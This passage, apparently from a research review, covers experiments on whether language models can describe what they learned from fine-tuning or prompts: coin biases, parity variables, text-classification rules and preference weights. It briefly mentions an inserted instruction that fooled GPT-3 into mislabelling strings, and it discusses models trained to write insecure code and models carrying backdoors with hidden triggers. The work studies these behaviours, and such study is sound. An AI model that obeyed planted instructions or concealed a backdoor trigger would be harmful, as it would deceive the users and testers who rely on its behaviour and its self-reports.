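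One flip says almost nothing about whether a coin's bias is 0.7 or 0.8. After *n* flips, the expected number of heads is 0.7*n* or 0.8*n*, with standard deviations of √(0.21*n*) and √(0.16*n*). To be right about 90% of the time whichever coin it is, the gap between the two expected counts has to cover 1.28 standard deviations on each side:

0.1*n* = 1.28 × (√(0.21*n*) + √(0.16*n*)), which gives *n* ≈ 121

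Treutlein and colleagues calculated the exact minimum, which is 122 flips, or 200 for 95% confidence. With 122 flips, the best rule is to answer 0.8 if at least 92 are heads. The training data held 1,500 flips per coin, much more than the minimum, and the models went through them four times.

To test whether a model had learned its coin's bias, the researchers told it that they had flipped KLS 100 times and asked whether 70 or 80 heads was more likely. Every model favored 80, but those trained on a 0.8 coin favored it more strongly than those trained on a 0.7 coin. From the probability each model gave to 80, the researchers could correctly sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models by the coin they were trained on.

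Suppose a model trained on 0.8 gives the answer "80" a probability of 0.75, and a model trained on 0.7 gives it 0.65. Their average score is (0.75 + 0.35)/2 = 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, yet someone with both models could easily tell them apart. With only one model, they would find "80" the more likely answer in either case and couldn't tell which bias the data had. So the sorting result shows that the models' answers carry some trace of the exact bias, but the more likely answer is wrong for half of the models.

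The models did better at identifying the direction of the bias. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline when it had to predict whether a coin was more likely to land heads, bet 25 or 75 on the outcome, or pick the coin most likely to land heads. It failed to tell a biased coin from a fair one. GPT-4 did very well on all four tasks.

### Does the answer describe the coin or the model?

The researchers then measured how often the models produced heads when completing the training snippets. They expected 0.8 for a 0.8 coin, because a model minimises its training loss by matching the frequencies in the data. Instead, every model trained on a 0.8 coin gave the favoured side a probability above 0.9. The average was 0.97 for 0.8 coins and 0.82 for 0.7 coins.

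This is a bigger departure than it may seem. If a model always gives heads 0.97 for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, its average loss is

−0.8 ln 0.97 − 0.2 ln 0.03 ≈ 0.73

A model that gave heads and tails equal probability would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so on this measure the exaggeration is worse than having learned nothing. Treutlein and colleagues don't know the cause but offer two guesses. One is that training a chatbot on human ratings, which is known to make its outputs less varied, has an effect that carries over here. The other is that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does something that usually helps but does harm on random data.

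Because the models exaggerate the coin's bias, their answers about 70 and 80 heads may describe their own behaviour rather than the training data. A model trained on a 0.7 coin produces heads 82% of the time, so its answer, "80", is wrong about the training data but nearly right about its own behaviour. A model trained on a 0.8 coin produces heads 97% of the time, and 80 is again the closer option. Both groups answered "80", as they would if they were describing their own behaviour faithfully, but a general preference for the larger number would produce the same answers.

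To test whether the models were reporting their own behaviour, Treutlein and colleagues scored them against their learned biases. In the published version of *Connecting the Dots*, the two choices became 0.82 and 0.97 instead of 0.7 and 0.8. If the models had been reporting their own behaviour, their scores should have gone up, but the multiple-choice scores didn't change. On another question, which asked each model to write code for the coin, including its probability of heads, the rescoring lowered GPT-3.5's score and raised GPT-4's. The researchers called the result inconclusive.

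The written question was too imprecise for this purpose, because any value within 0.1 of the target counted as correct. An answer of 0.88 for a 0.8 coin would be correct whether the target was 0.8 or 0.97. The wording was also ambiguous. A question about KLS appears to be about a coin, but nothing in training separates the coin's bias from the model's own tendency to print "H", and none of the questions made clear which of the two the model should report.

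### Eight variables behind a list of sums

The third task, parity learning, is a standard hard problem in the theory of machine learning. A Boolean variable can only be 0 or 1. The learner never sees the variables, only whether the sum of several of them is even (0) or odd (1). Suppose there are three variables, with X1 = 1, X2 = 0 and X3 = 0, and the training examples are:

- X1 + X2 + X3 is odd
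- X1 + X2 is odd
- X2 + X3 is even

The first example leaves four possibilities: only X1 is 1, only X2 is 1, only X3 is 1, or all three are. Each variable is 1 in exactly two of the four, so this example alone gives no information about the value of any single variable. Combined with the other examples, it determines all three. X2 + X3 is even and X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, so X1 must be 1. X1 + X2 is odd, so X2 must be 0. X3 must then also be 0, because X2 + X3 is even.

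This is easy to work out with a pencil, but hard for a model that adjusts its weights a little after each example, because partial knowledge barely improves its accuracy. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right about each of five variables would correctly tell whether their sum is odd or even only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The experiment used eight variables with random five-letter names, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each of the 32,000 training examples was a piece of Python code that printed the parity of four, five or six variables. The researchers drew the variables with replacement, so a sum could include the same one twice, and the two copies cancel out. This makes the task easier than the textbook version. About 18% of five-variable sums reduce to a single variable, as A + B + A + C + B reduces to C. If the three lengths were equally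 common, that applies to about 1,900 examples. A model still has to cancel the pairs, but it doesn't always have to solve a system of equations.

When asked directly for a variable's value, in Python or in plain English, the GPT-3.5 models gave the correct value an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike with the cities, nothing in pretraining suggests what value a variable like HKDHS should have, so the 80% doesn't depend on a lucky choice of latent.

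The models could also use the values in other code, for example to divide a variable by 3 or to decide which of two words a program prints. For several of these questions, the researchers had to put worked examples with other variables in the prompt. After fine-tuning on thousands of examples in which every answer was 0 or 1, the models tended to answer 0 or 1 to everything, even when the question called for "True" or "False". Some wrong answers in this task are therefore failures of format, and the model may have learned the right value but be unable to give it in the form requested.

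The researchers repeated only the parity task outside OpenAI's service. They trained LoRA adapters on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, whose weights are public. Both models beat the baseline after training on 384,000 examples, 12 times as many as GPT-3.5 received, though they may not have needed that many. Their success makes it unlikely that the ability comes from an undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning.

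### The same examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning beat in-context learning on all five tasks, and lack of information doesn't explain why in-context learning failed on these three. Two hundred flips of one coin are enough to tell a bias of 0.7 from a bias of 0.8 with 95% confidence, and 200 random sums nearly always determine the values of all eight variables. In-context learning improved little or not at all when the number of examples rose from 10 to 200. On the cities task, the newer GPT-4o, with the clues in its prompt, did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than the fine-tuned models.

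The comparison favors fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model was trained on up to 32,000 examples relevant to a question, whereas the unmodified model had to draw its conclusion from a prompt in one go. Treutlein and colleagues picked the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do and didn't try to improve the prompts. They explicitly don't claim that fine-tuning is better in general. Chain of thought, which they didn't allow, would probably change the results most for parity, where the solution is a short series of simple steps that a current reasoning model could write out. They left that test to future work.

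Newer models still have some trouble using what they learn from a prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models read a long random walk through a hidden arrangement of states, such as a line, and then had to use that arrangement in a different task. Frontier reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, did better than models with public weights, especially when the arrangement was a line, but they didn't fully solve the task. Most models did reasonably well when the prompt described the arrangement outright. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in turning the examples into a usable description, which the 2024 tasks also require.

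### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on four of the five tasks (all except the 19 functions), with the same data and settings as GPT-3.5. They had chosen those settings using only GPT-3.5, which if anything put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. GPT-4 still scored higher on average on questions about the latent in all four tasks.

Better learning of the training task explains GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 only for the cities, where its typical distance error was about 180 km and GPT-3.5's was about 280 km. On the coins, the unnamed pairs of functions and parity, GPT-4 was no better at the training task but still did better on the questions that followed. (A sentence in the paper's appendix swaps the two models, but the charts agree with the main text.) So two models can learn a task equally well and differ in how much they can say about it. With the functions, too, a model's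 accuracy was only weakly linked to how well it defined them.

It is less clear why GPT-4 does better. It may form a more usable representation of the latent, or it may just reason better from the same one. Treutlein and colleagues think general reasoning skill accounts for part of its lead on the coins, where many questions ask for a decision such as how much to bet. GPT-4 had no advantage on questions about a coin's exact bias, perhaps because both models had learned an exaggerated bias.

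OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of either model, and its fine-tuning may work differently for each, so the researchers don't attribute the difference to GPT-4's greater size. The Llama 3 models are a better test of the effect of size, since they are from one family and were trained the same way. The 70-billion-parameter model was better at using the variables in string formatting and if-statements, but the 8-billion-parameter model was better at stating their values.

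## Rules for classifying text, with the examples in view

In the experiments on functions, cities, coins and Boolean variables, the test prompt held no training examples, so a model that failed to state the latent might have stored it badly. ArticulateRules, a dataset by Sherburn and colleagues, tests in-context learning instead. Dozens of labelled examples are still in the prompt when the model has to state the rule, so missing evidence can't explain a failure. The researchers did most of the work by June 2023, on GPT-3 and GPT-4, so their scores are out of date.

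### Labelling strings of five words

Each input is a string of five lowercase words or digits, such as "pig dog 4 cat lizard", and its label is True if it fits a hidden rule and False if it doesn't. The 29 kinds of rule include "contains the word W", "ends with the word W" and "the words are in alphabetical order". A program fills in new words for each problem, so one problem may be about "lizard" and the next about "frog".

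The prompt describes the pattern as very simple and explainable in plain English, then gives 32 labelled strings, or 64 in the tests without fine-tuning. The model has to label a new string, choose between two descriptions of the rule, or write the rule in its own words. The researchers solved some problems by hand and found that 16 examples were enough for a person to work out every rule, including the most complex. GPT-4 graded the written rules, and its grades matched a human's about 95% of the time.

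### What altered strings can settle

If "cat" and a digit appear in every True example, the rule could be about the word "cat", the letters c-a-t inside any word, or cats in any language. Sherburn and colleagues wrote 15 kinds of alteration to tell such rules apart. They changed a word's case, misspelled it, put a space inside it ("fro g"), or replaced it with a synonym or a translation. For the rule "contains the word 'cat' and a digit", the string "pig dog 4 gato lizard" is False, because "gato" is Spanish for "cat". A model that labels it True is responding to the word's meaning, not its spelling. They also inserted an instruction to label the string True, which fooled GPT-3 93% of the time.

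Even perfect accuracy can't prove that a model follows the intended rule, as the earlier example with the made-up word "zyrpluk" showed. With about 30 test strings per rule, a model that mislabels one string in ten would also get them all right about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). So the researchers settled for at least 90% accuracy on kinds of alteration that the model had not trained on. They argue that a model whose labels match the rule this closely could reasonably be expected to state it, because the rule predicts those labels and fits in one short sentence.

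### GPT-3 after fine-tuning

With 32 examples in the prompt, the original GPT-3 labelled more than 90% of ordinary strings correctly for only 5 of the 29 kinds of rule. Rewording the prompt, adding examples and asking for written reasoning made little difference. Fine-tuning on 300 labelling problems raised the number to 20. The researchers kept ten kinds of rule and trained the model on another 500 problems with altered strings. It then labelled at least 97% of ordinary strings and 92% of altered strings correctly for every one of the ten. (Their introduction puts the minimum at 95%, but two rules fell slightly short of that on altered strings.)

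They then asked this model 200 times to write the rule, and it was never right. Each prompt held twice as many examples as a person needs. The word in the rule changed from problem to problem, so fine-tuning can only have made GPT-3 better at picking up rules from the prompt. It still had to find the word, such as "lizard", in the examples each time rather than recall it from its weights.

Next, Sherburn and colleagues trained the model on correct explanations of nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. For the multiple-choice test, they held out two kinds at a time instead, so that the model couldn't find the answer by elimination. Random guessing would score 50% on that test.

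| Rule | Picks the right description (%) | Picks it after training on such questions (%) | Writes the rule after training on explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W and W′ in sorted order | 81 | 50 | 40 |
| Contains W and a digit | 68 | 76 | 15 |
| Contains W | 60 | 95 | 5 |
| Contains W at least k times | 77 | 97 | 0 |
| Contains W and W′ | 84 | 95 | 0 |
| Repeats W and contains W′ | 65 | 86 | 0 |
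| Does not contain W | 17 | 92 | 0 |
| Starts with W | 32 | 74 | 0 |
| Does not start with W | 8 | 73 | 0 |
| Ends with W | 44 | 57 | 0 |

After training on explanations, the model still scored 0% on seven of the ten rules and averaged only 6%. It did better on multiple choice. Before the extra training, it averaged about 54%, hardly better than guessing, and scored above 50% on six rules (the paper's introduction gives five, but its results section and detailed figures agree on six). After the training, it averaged about 79% and scored above 50% on nine rules, but above 95% on only two.

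The scores of 8% and 17% are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was consistently choosing the wrong description when the rule was a negative. It may have preferred whichever description looked more like the strings in the prompt, a shortcut that Sherburn and colleagues mention as a possible flaw in the test. Oddly, the rule about sorted order had the best written score, but accuracy on it fell from 81% to chance after training on multiple-choice questions.

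The wrong written answers usually named the right word. For the rule "contains the word 'broke'", the model wrote that "broke" was in position 4 and not capitalised. GPT-3.5 made a similar near miss when it gave x + 2 for x + 5. The researchers read hundreds of the written answers, looking for any that described the model's labels better than the intended rule did. They found none, so the wrong answers weren't accurate descriptions of some other rule the model was using.

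One weakness of the result is that the model's labels were less robust than the 92% suggests. When the researchers tested the model on a kind of alteration they had left out of training, it exceeded 90% accuracy on only three of the ten rules when the alteration was Markdown styling, such as asterisks around a word, and on six when it was inserted spaces. The model may have been following something rougher than the intended rule, in which case even a correct statement of that rule would not be fully faithful to how it classified the text.

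The other is that ten kinds of rule give a model little variety to learn from. Rewording the explanations raised the score on the easiest rule from one right answer in 20 to only three, and adding written reasoning changed nothing, but the researchers accept that they may not have tried hard enough. Their untested guess about the cause is that fine-tuning may just have added a last step that turns the model's activations into a label, a step the model would have no way to describe.

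### The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4

The researchers also tested models without fine-tuning. For each model, they picked the three rules it handled best, so the scores in this table come from different rules for different models. Curie is a smaller relative of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings (%) | Labels altered strings (%) | Picks the description (%) | Writes the rule (%) |
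|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 94 | 76 | 44 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |

Each model wrote 96 answers, so the last column amounts to 1, 7 and 69 correct rules. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were almost equally good at labelling, but GPT-4 stated the rule about ten times as often. Sherburn and colleagues think part of the difference comes from GPT-4's training in following instructions, which the original GPT-3 never had. They doubt that this explains all of it, because their fine-tuned GPT-3 did so badly. The fine-tuned model's result is weak evidence, though, because training a model to output True or False teaches it very little about answering questions.

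It's also unclear whether GPT-4's 72% reflects self-knowledge. GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from the examples, as any reader could, and the researchers acknowledge that their test can't distinguish this from GPT-4 reporting the process behind its own labels. The fine-tuning experiments kept examples out of the test prompt for this reason.

### Good predictions from newer models, poor descriptions

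Newer models are very good at predicting from examples in the prompt. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models of 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy points from randomly generated curves. The models' errors were generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression, a standard statistical method that was given the type of curve in advance. They were far lower than the errors of a method that copies the nearest known point. The researchers didn't ask the models to describe the curves, which have no short formula.

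A rule may also be hard to state because the model hasn't learned it as a rule. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used a task in which people learn an invented adjective from examples, such as "wudsy" for objects that are blue or small but not both. Some language models matched human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier models, which build rules explicitly from logical symbols. The researchers point out that a neural network might do this with operations that only partly resemble "and" and "or", or by similarity alone. If so, the logical rule would describe most of the model's answers but not how it reached them, and perhaps no short sentence would be fully accurate.

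*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of the gap. It gave four open-weight models 100 or 200 labelled cases, each with seven or eight attributes that could be low, medium or high. Only a few attributes mattered. For example, a case might be positive if the first attribute was low and the third was medium or high. The study also checked that only one rule of the permitted kind fitted the cases. Without this check, a model could state a different rule that fitted equally well, and it would be unfair to mark it wrong, a problem that often spoils such tests.

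The models labelled 67–83% of new cases correctly when they answered directly. When they had to state the rule and the researchers used it to label the same cases, accuracy fell to 50–63% (guessing gives 50%). For Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model, switching to the stated rule turned 84 right answers wrong and 18 wrong answers right. Across the four models, the stated rule gave the wrong label for 32–39% of the cases that the models had labelled correctly.

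None of the stated rules listed exactly the right attributes, because the models included nearly all the available ones, between 6.6 and 7.5 on average. In a rule joined by "or", each extra attribute gives a case another way to qualify, so a rule with seven or eight attributes is true of almost every case. Such a rule scores about 50% on a test set that is half positive and half negative, and the stated "or" rules scored 50% or 51%.

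Liu and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the models can't apply a rule, since accuracy was much higher when the prompt gave them the true one. Asking for written reasoning first didn't reliably help. But a much smaller model fine-tuned on both tasks recovered 97% of the rules from their examples, so the gap isn't a fixed limit. Direct predictions were far from perfect, though, and a model that gets 70% right may not be following any single rule it could state. The four models also date from 2024 and early 2025, well behind the current frontier.

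### When the words contradict the numbers

A model's description of a function can also contradict its numerical predictions. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed models a few points from an unknown function and asked for its value at many other inputs. The answers often formed a smooth curve, even though the model answered each question separately. In a side experiment, Lei and Cooper asked for a one-sentence description of the pattern, a label from a fixed list such as "bell-shaped" or "linear increasing", and a confidence score.

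In some trials the predictions formed a rising line, but the model chose "unclear" with low confidence. In another, the visible pattern was rising, but the model labelled it a falling line. In others, the label was right. Lei and Cooper explain that a model can predict one value by continuing a local pattern, but to describe the pattern it must combine all the points into one overall shape. They present these trials as illustrations and don't report how often the mismatch occurs.

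Answering "linear decreasing" for rising points is a more serious mismatch than answering "unclear", because it is wrong whether the question is about the function or the model's own predictions. Many functions fit a handful of points, so "unclear" may be a sensible answer about the function, even if it describes the model's predictions poorly. The question didn't specify which of these the model should describe, and the same ambiguity complicated the biased coin case.

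### How far the gap has closed

The best evidence that newer models do better comes from grid puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the model has to state the rule and apply it to a new grid. With the grids written as numbers, o3 solved up to 77% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures. In over 90% of the answers that the researchers examined, the model's output grid matched its stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct.

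The models' stated rules were often not the ones the puzzles' designers intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. It is still a useful self-report, because it shows exactly why Gemini's answer was wrong. When the models saw the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply (o3 scored 6% without extra tools at the same reasoning setting), but a substantial share of their rules still captured the intended idea.

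This is an easier test than ArticulateRules. The model gives its rule and its grid in the same answer, so it can make one fit the other, and the rule only has to predict one grid rather than many strings.

Two other recent studies find that models tend to perform better when they state rules better, though neither shows that one causes the other. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which uses text games, the rank correlation between how well models stated the rules and how efficiently they played was 0.54 across 48 model-task pairs, compared with 0.85 for people. The researchers note that models may sometimes succeed by retrieving similar examples rather than finding the rule. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that models that state more accurate rules also give more accurate answers on tasks with images. Stronger models would probably be better at both,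 so these correlations are weak evidence of whether a particular rule explains a particular answer.

None of these later studies repeats the ArticulateRules test, so there is no current score to compare with GPT-4's 72%. Today's frontier models would probably state most of its simple rules correctly, since GPT-4 already did so in 2023 for nearly three-quarters of the rules it handled best. The gap between applying a rule and stating it is still wide when a model predicts without reasoning and has to give the rule separately. A reasoning model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and then use it to answer, in which case the rule it states is the one that produced the answer.

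## Preferences and habits learned from choices

The coin experiment left open whether a model was describing the coin or its own tendency to print heads. This ambiguity mostly disappears when the model learns a policy, a consistent way of choosing, because it then has no outside object to describe. Two experiments from 2025 asked models about policies they had learned from examples of choices. The policy in one was a set of numbers, so a vague answer couldn't pass as correct, while the other used broad habits, such as taking risks.

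### From weights to a choice

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A positive weight means the character wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight means the character wants less.

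The character picks the option with the higher score:

score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Here ωᵢ is the weight on attribute *i*, and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The flats, ranges and weights in the following example are invented.

| Attribute (range) | Weight | Flat A | Flat B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
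| Floor area (50–150 m²) | −60 | 120 | 80 | −42 | −18 |
| Ceiling height (2.2–3.2 m) | +20 | 2.7 | 2.4 | +10 | +4 |
| Daylight (0–10 hours) | +100 | 4 | 6 | +40 | +60 |
| Distance to station (0–2 km) | −30 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −6 | −15 |
| Monthly charge (£0–500) | +10 | 100 | 300 | +2 | +6 |
| Total | | | | 4 | 37 |

Flat A's 120 m² is 70% of the way from 50 to 150, so its size contributes −60 × 0.7 = −42 points. Flat B scores 37 and Flat A scores 4, although Flat A is larger, cheaper and closer to the station, and has higher ceilings. Most people would probably choose A, so common sense doesn't help to work out what this character wants.

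Each training example contained the two lists of attribute values and the letter of the preferred option, but not the weights. The models saw 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. A single preference for Flat B fits the weights in the table, but it also fits a character who considers only daylight, or one who prefers high charges, so the model has to find weights that fit all 50 choices.

### Measuring the weights a model really uses

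Fine-tuning may leave a model with weights somewhat different from those the researchers chose, so a test of faithfulness has to compare the model's report with the weights behind its own choices. To estimate those weights, Plunkett and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model 50 new pairs of options per character, each in a separate conversation, and fitted a logistic regression to its choices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅)), where dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

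P(A) is the predicted probability that the model picks option A, and dᵢ is the difference between the two options on attribute *i*, divided by the attribute's range. For daylight in the example, d = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. The regression finds the five β values that best fit the choices. A model that keeps picking the brighter flat even when it is worse in other ways will get a large β for daylight. The overall size of the βs depends on how consistent the choices are, and their relative sizes show how much each attribute counts. The researchers therefore compared sets of weights by their correlation, which ignores overall size.

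The weights estimated this way had a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini with the ones the researchers had drawn. Both models had learned the policies well, and part of the gap from a perfect correlation may be noise from estimating five weights from 50 choices.

### Stating the weights

The researchers then showed each model pairs of options and asked how heavily it weighted each of five attributes, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model had to reply with only the attribute names and numbers, without choosing an option. They asked ten such questions per character, each in a separate conversation, and averaged the answers. Neither model had been trained on this kind of question.

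The stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. To find out how much of this was guesswork, the researchers asked the original models the same questions, and their answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from earlier choices in the conversation, because no conversation contained both choices and reports.

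As with the coins, a model asked about Macbeth's choice of condo could be describing Macbeth rather than itself. In an online summary of *Self-interpretability* (2025), the researchers say they found similar results when they later dropped the characters and instructed the models to make their own choices.

### What a correlation of 0.5 is worth

A correlation of 0.5 is far from zero, but a single stated weight is still not very informative. The stated weights account for about a quarter (0.5²) of the variation in the real ones. Random weights between −100 and 100 have a standard deviation of about 58, and knowing the stated weight reduces this to 58 × √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 50.

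The sign is easier to get right than the size. If the stated and real weights both roughly followed bell curves centred on zero, the chance that they had the same sign would be

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

which is two in three when *r* is 0.5. So if a model says that it prefers small flats, it really does choose as if it preferred them about two times out of three, and a coin toss would be right half the time. A strongly stated preference is more reliable than this, and one near zero less.

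Under similar assumptions, the formula also implies that all five stated weights together would predict the model's choice between two random options about two times in three, as before. An observer without the stated weights would predict half of the choices correctly, so the weights would score (0.67 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.33 on the simulatability measure of Mayne and colleagues. This is near the top of the range they found for unmodified models, but an observer using the weights would still make two-thirds as many errors as one without them.

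The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because noise in the estimated weights lowers the measured one. If the estimates correlated at 0.9 with the weights the model actually uses, a measured 0.54 would imply a true correlation of 0.54/0.9 = 0.60.

### Practice at reporting

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again on 50 examples of correct reports, one for each of 50 characters, and tested them on the other 50 characters. They repeated this with the two groups swapped. The average correlation rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. By the formula above, a stated weight would now have the right sign about 77% of the time. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

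They also tested whether the gain carried over to decisions the models had never been trained to make. They used 100 new characters with new choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and gave no examples, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions about what each character would like. After training on reports for all 100 original characters, the correlation between stated and real weights in these new decisions rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

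This is a striking result for so little training, but random weights no longer rule out guessing. A model that uses common sense both to choose cereals and to describe its choices will often be right without knowing anything about itself. Such guessing might explain a good part of the 0.46, though not the rise.

The rise could come from models learning what the sign of a weight means. The prompt specifies numbers from −100 to 100 but doesn't explain that a negative weight means "less is better". A model that strongly avoids noisy vacuum cleaners might report 80 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the researchers expected −80. Fifty or 100 correct examples would teach the convention, and the improvement would carry over to every new decision. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from a better ability to report weights.

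Without such training, models are only moderately good at identifying even the most important factor in their decisions. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the attribute a model named as most important matched the one that best explained its choices in 57% of cases about drugs, 70% about policy and 56% about software. Some mismatches came from close trade-offs between several attributes, but others remained when one attribute clearly dominated.

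### Good choices come before good reports

GPT-4o's parameters are not public, so a test of how the ability develops had to use other models. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 characters on Alibaba's Qwen3 models that have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended weights and the weights behind their choices, but only the largest began to report its new weights accurately.

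Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest Qwen3 model reported their weights better than chance, presumably because common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. Fine-tuning changed their choices, but their reports didn't change to match. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlations became negative, meaning the models tended to state the opposite of what they did. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

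The 32-billion-parameter model shows the delay most clearly. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. A researcher who stopped at step 1,000 would have concluded that the model couldn't describe a policy it followed well. There was a similar gap between how well models applied the arithmetic functions and how well they described them.

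With Google's Gemma 4 models, accurate reports again appeared only at the larger size, 31 billion parameters. Depending on the training settings, reports either improved alongside choices, without the earlier delay, or stayed poor throughout. Among the runs that learned to choose well, some reached a report accuracy of 0.8 or more, and all the others stayed at 0.3 or below. A model's size and task accuracy therefore don't determine whether it can describe its policy.

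When Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, and their accuracy did not collapse early. This was a single run, and the model may have worked out its weights by reasoning in writing about several imaginary purchases.

### Risky choices and insecure code

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices between gambles and safer options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward or a smaller guaranteed one. Some models were trained only on examples where the gamble was chosen, and others only on examples where the safer option was chosen. No example described the model or its attitude to risk. When asked about themselves, the models reported the tendency they had learned. A model trained to write insecure code also described its code as insecure.

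Training some models on risky choices and others on cautious ones serves as a control. If the questions alone led models to call themselves bold, the cautious models would have done so too. The answers must therefore come from training. Either the models examined their own tendencies or, as Plunkett and colleagues point out, training on risky choices also gave them a habit of calling themselves risk-seeking.

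The effect also appears in models with public weights. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and code experiments and Betley's third task, a game called Make Me Say. The model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a target word, such as "ring", without using it. They trained each model twice, once with LoRA adapters on all layers and once with a minimal adapter on a single layer. They then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

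| Trained behaviour | Model | Correct, all layers (%) | Correct, one layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2, 9B | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5 Coder, 32B | 82 | 85 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | Gemma 2, 27B | 72 | 66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | Gemma 2, 27B | 68 | 56 |

The last column slightly overstates the results, because it gives the result from the best layer for each task. A bigger problem is that Bozoukov and colleagues don't report how the models answered before fine-tuning. Several questions offer only two answers, such as "risk" and "safety", so a model that hadn't been fine-tuned would sometimes give the matching one.

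A later step in their study offers a rough substitute. They extracted steering vectors that reproduced the trained behaviour, then asked each steered model about a different behaviour. With a vector for risk-taking, 18–22% of answers described the model's code as insecure. With a vector for insecure code, 10–11% described the model as risk-seeking. These rates are much lower than those in the table, which suggests that training on the matching behaviour matters a great deal, but a steered model is not the same as an unmodified one.

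Other researchers find the ability less dependable than a score of 100% suggests. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains an extra adapter to draw out such reports, calls the ability unreliable in models that have not been trained to give them. The risk questions are also among the easiest possible, because each answer is one word, or one number between 0 and 100, about a tendency that shows in every training example.

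### Hidden triggers

Betley and colleagues also studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might take gambles when a message includes a certain odd phrase and otherwise choose safe options. The models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, even when the question didn't contain the trigger, but by default they couldn't state the trigger.

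The reversal curse would predict this failure. During training, the trigger comes before the risky choice, but to name the trigger, the model must go from the behaviour back to the phrase. Models' success at inverting functions doesn't carry over to this case, because the link between an odd phrase and taking risks is arbitrary.

This seriously limits what people can learn about a model by asking it. Someone who planted a backdoor would choose a phrase that ordinary tests don't include, so a tester would need to know the phrase. A model's answer that it has a backdoor is still useful, since it gives the tester a reason to keep looking.

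### Could the model be imagining its own answers?

A model could say that it prefers risk to safety without having any stored knowledge of its policy. It could silently work out whether it would take a typical gamble and answer accordingly, a process known as self-simulation. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers and found that each model did this better than other models trained on the same data. They acknowledge that self-simulation could explain this result. A model that can generate its own response has an obvious advantage over one that has only been trained on examples of that model's behavior.

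Imagined answers would easily explain the risk reports, but they explain the stated weights much less well. One imagined choice between two flats shows only which flat has the higher total. To get five weights this way, a model would have to imagine many choices and fit something like a regression to them, all without writing anything down. Knowledge of a backdoor is also hard to explain this way, because a model's imagined answer to a question without the trigger would be ordinary and give no sign of the backdoor.

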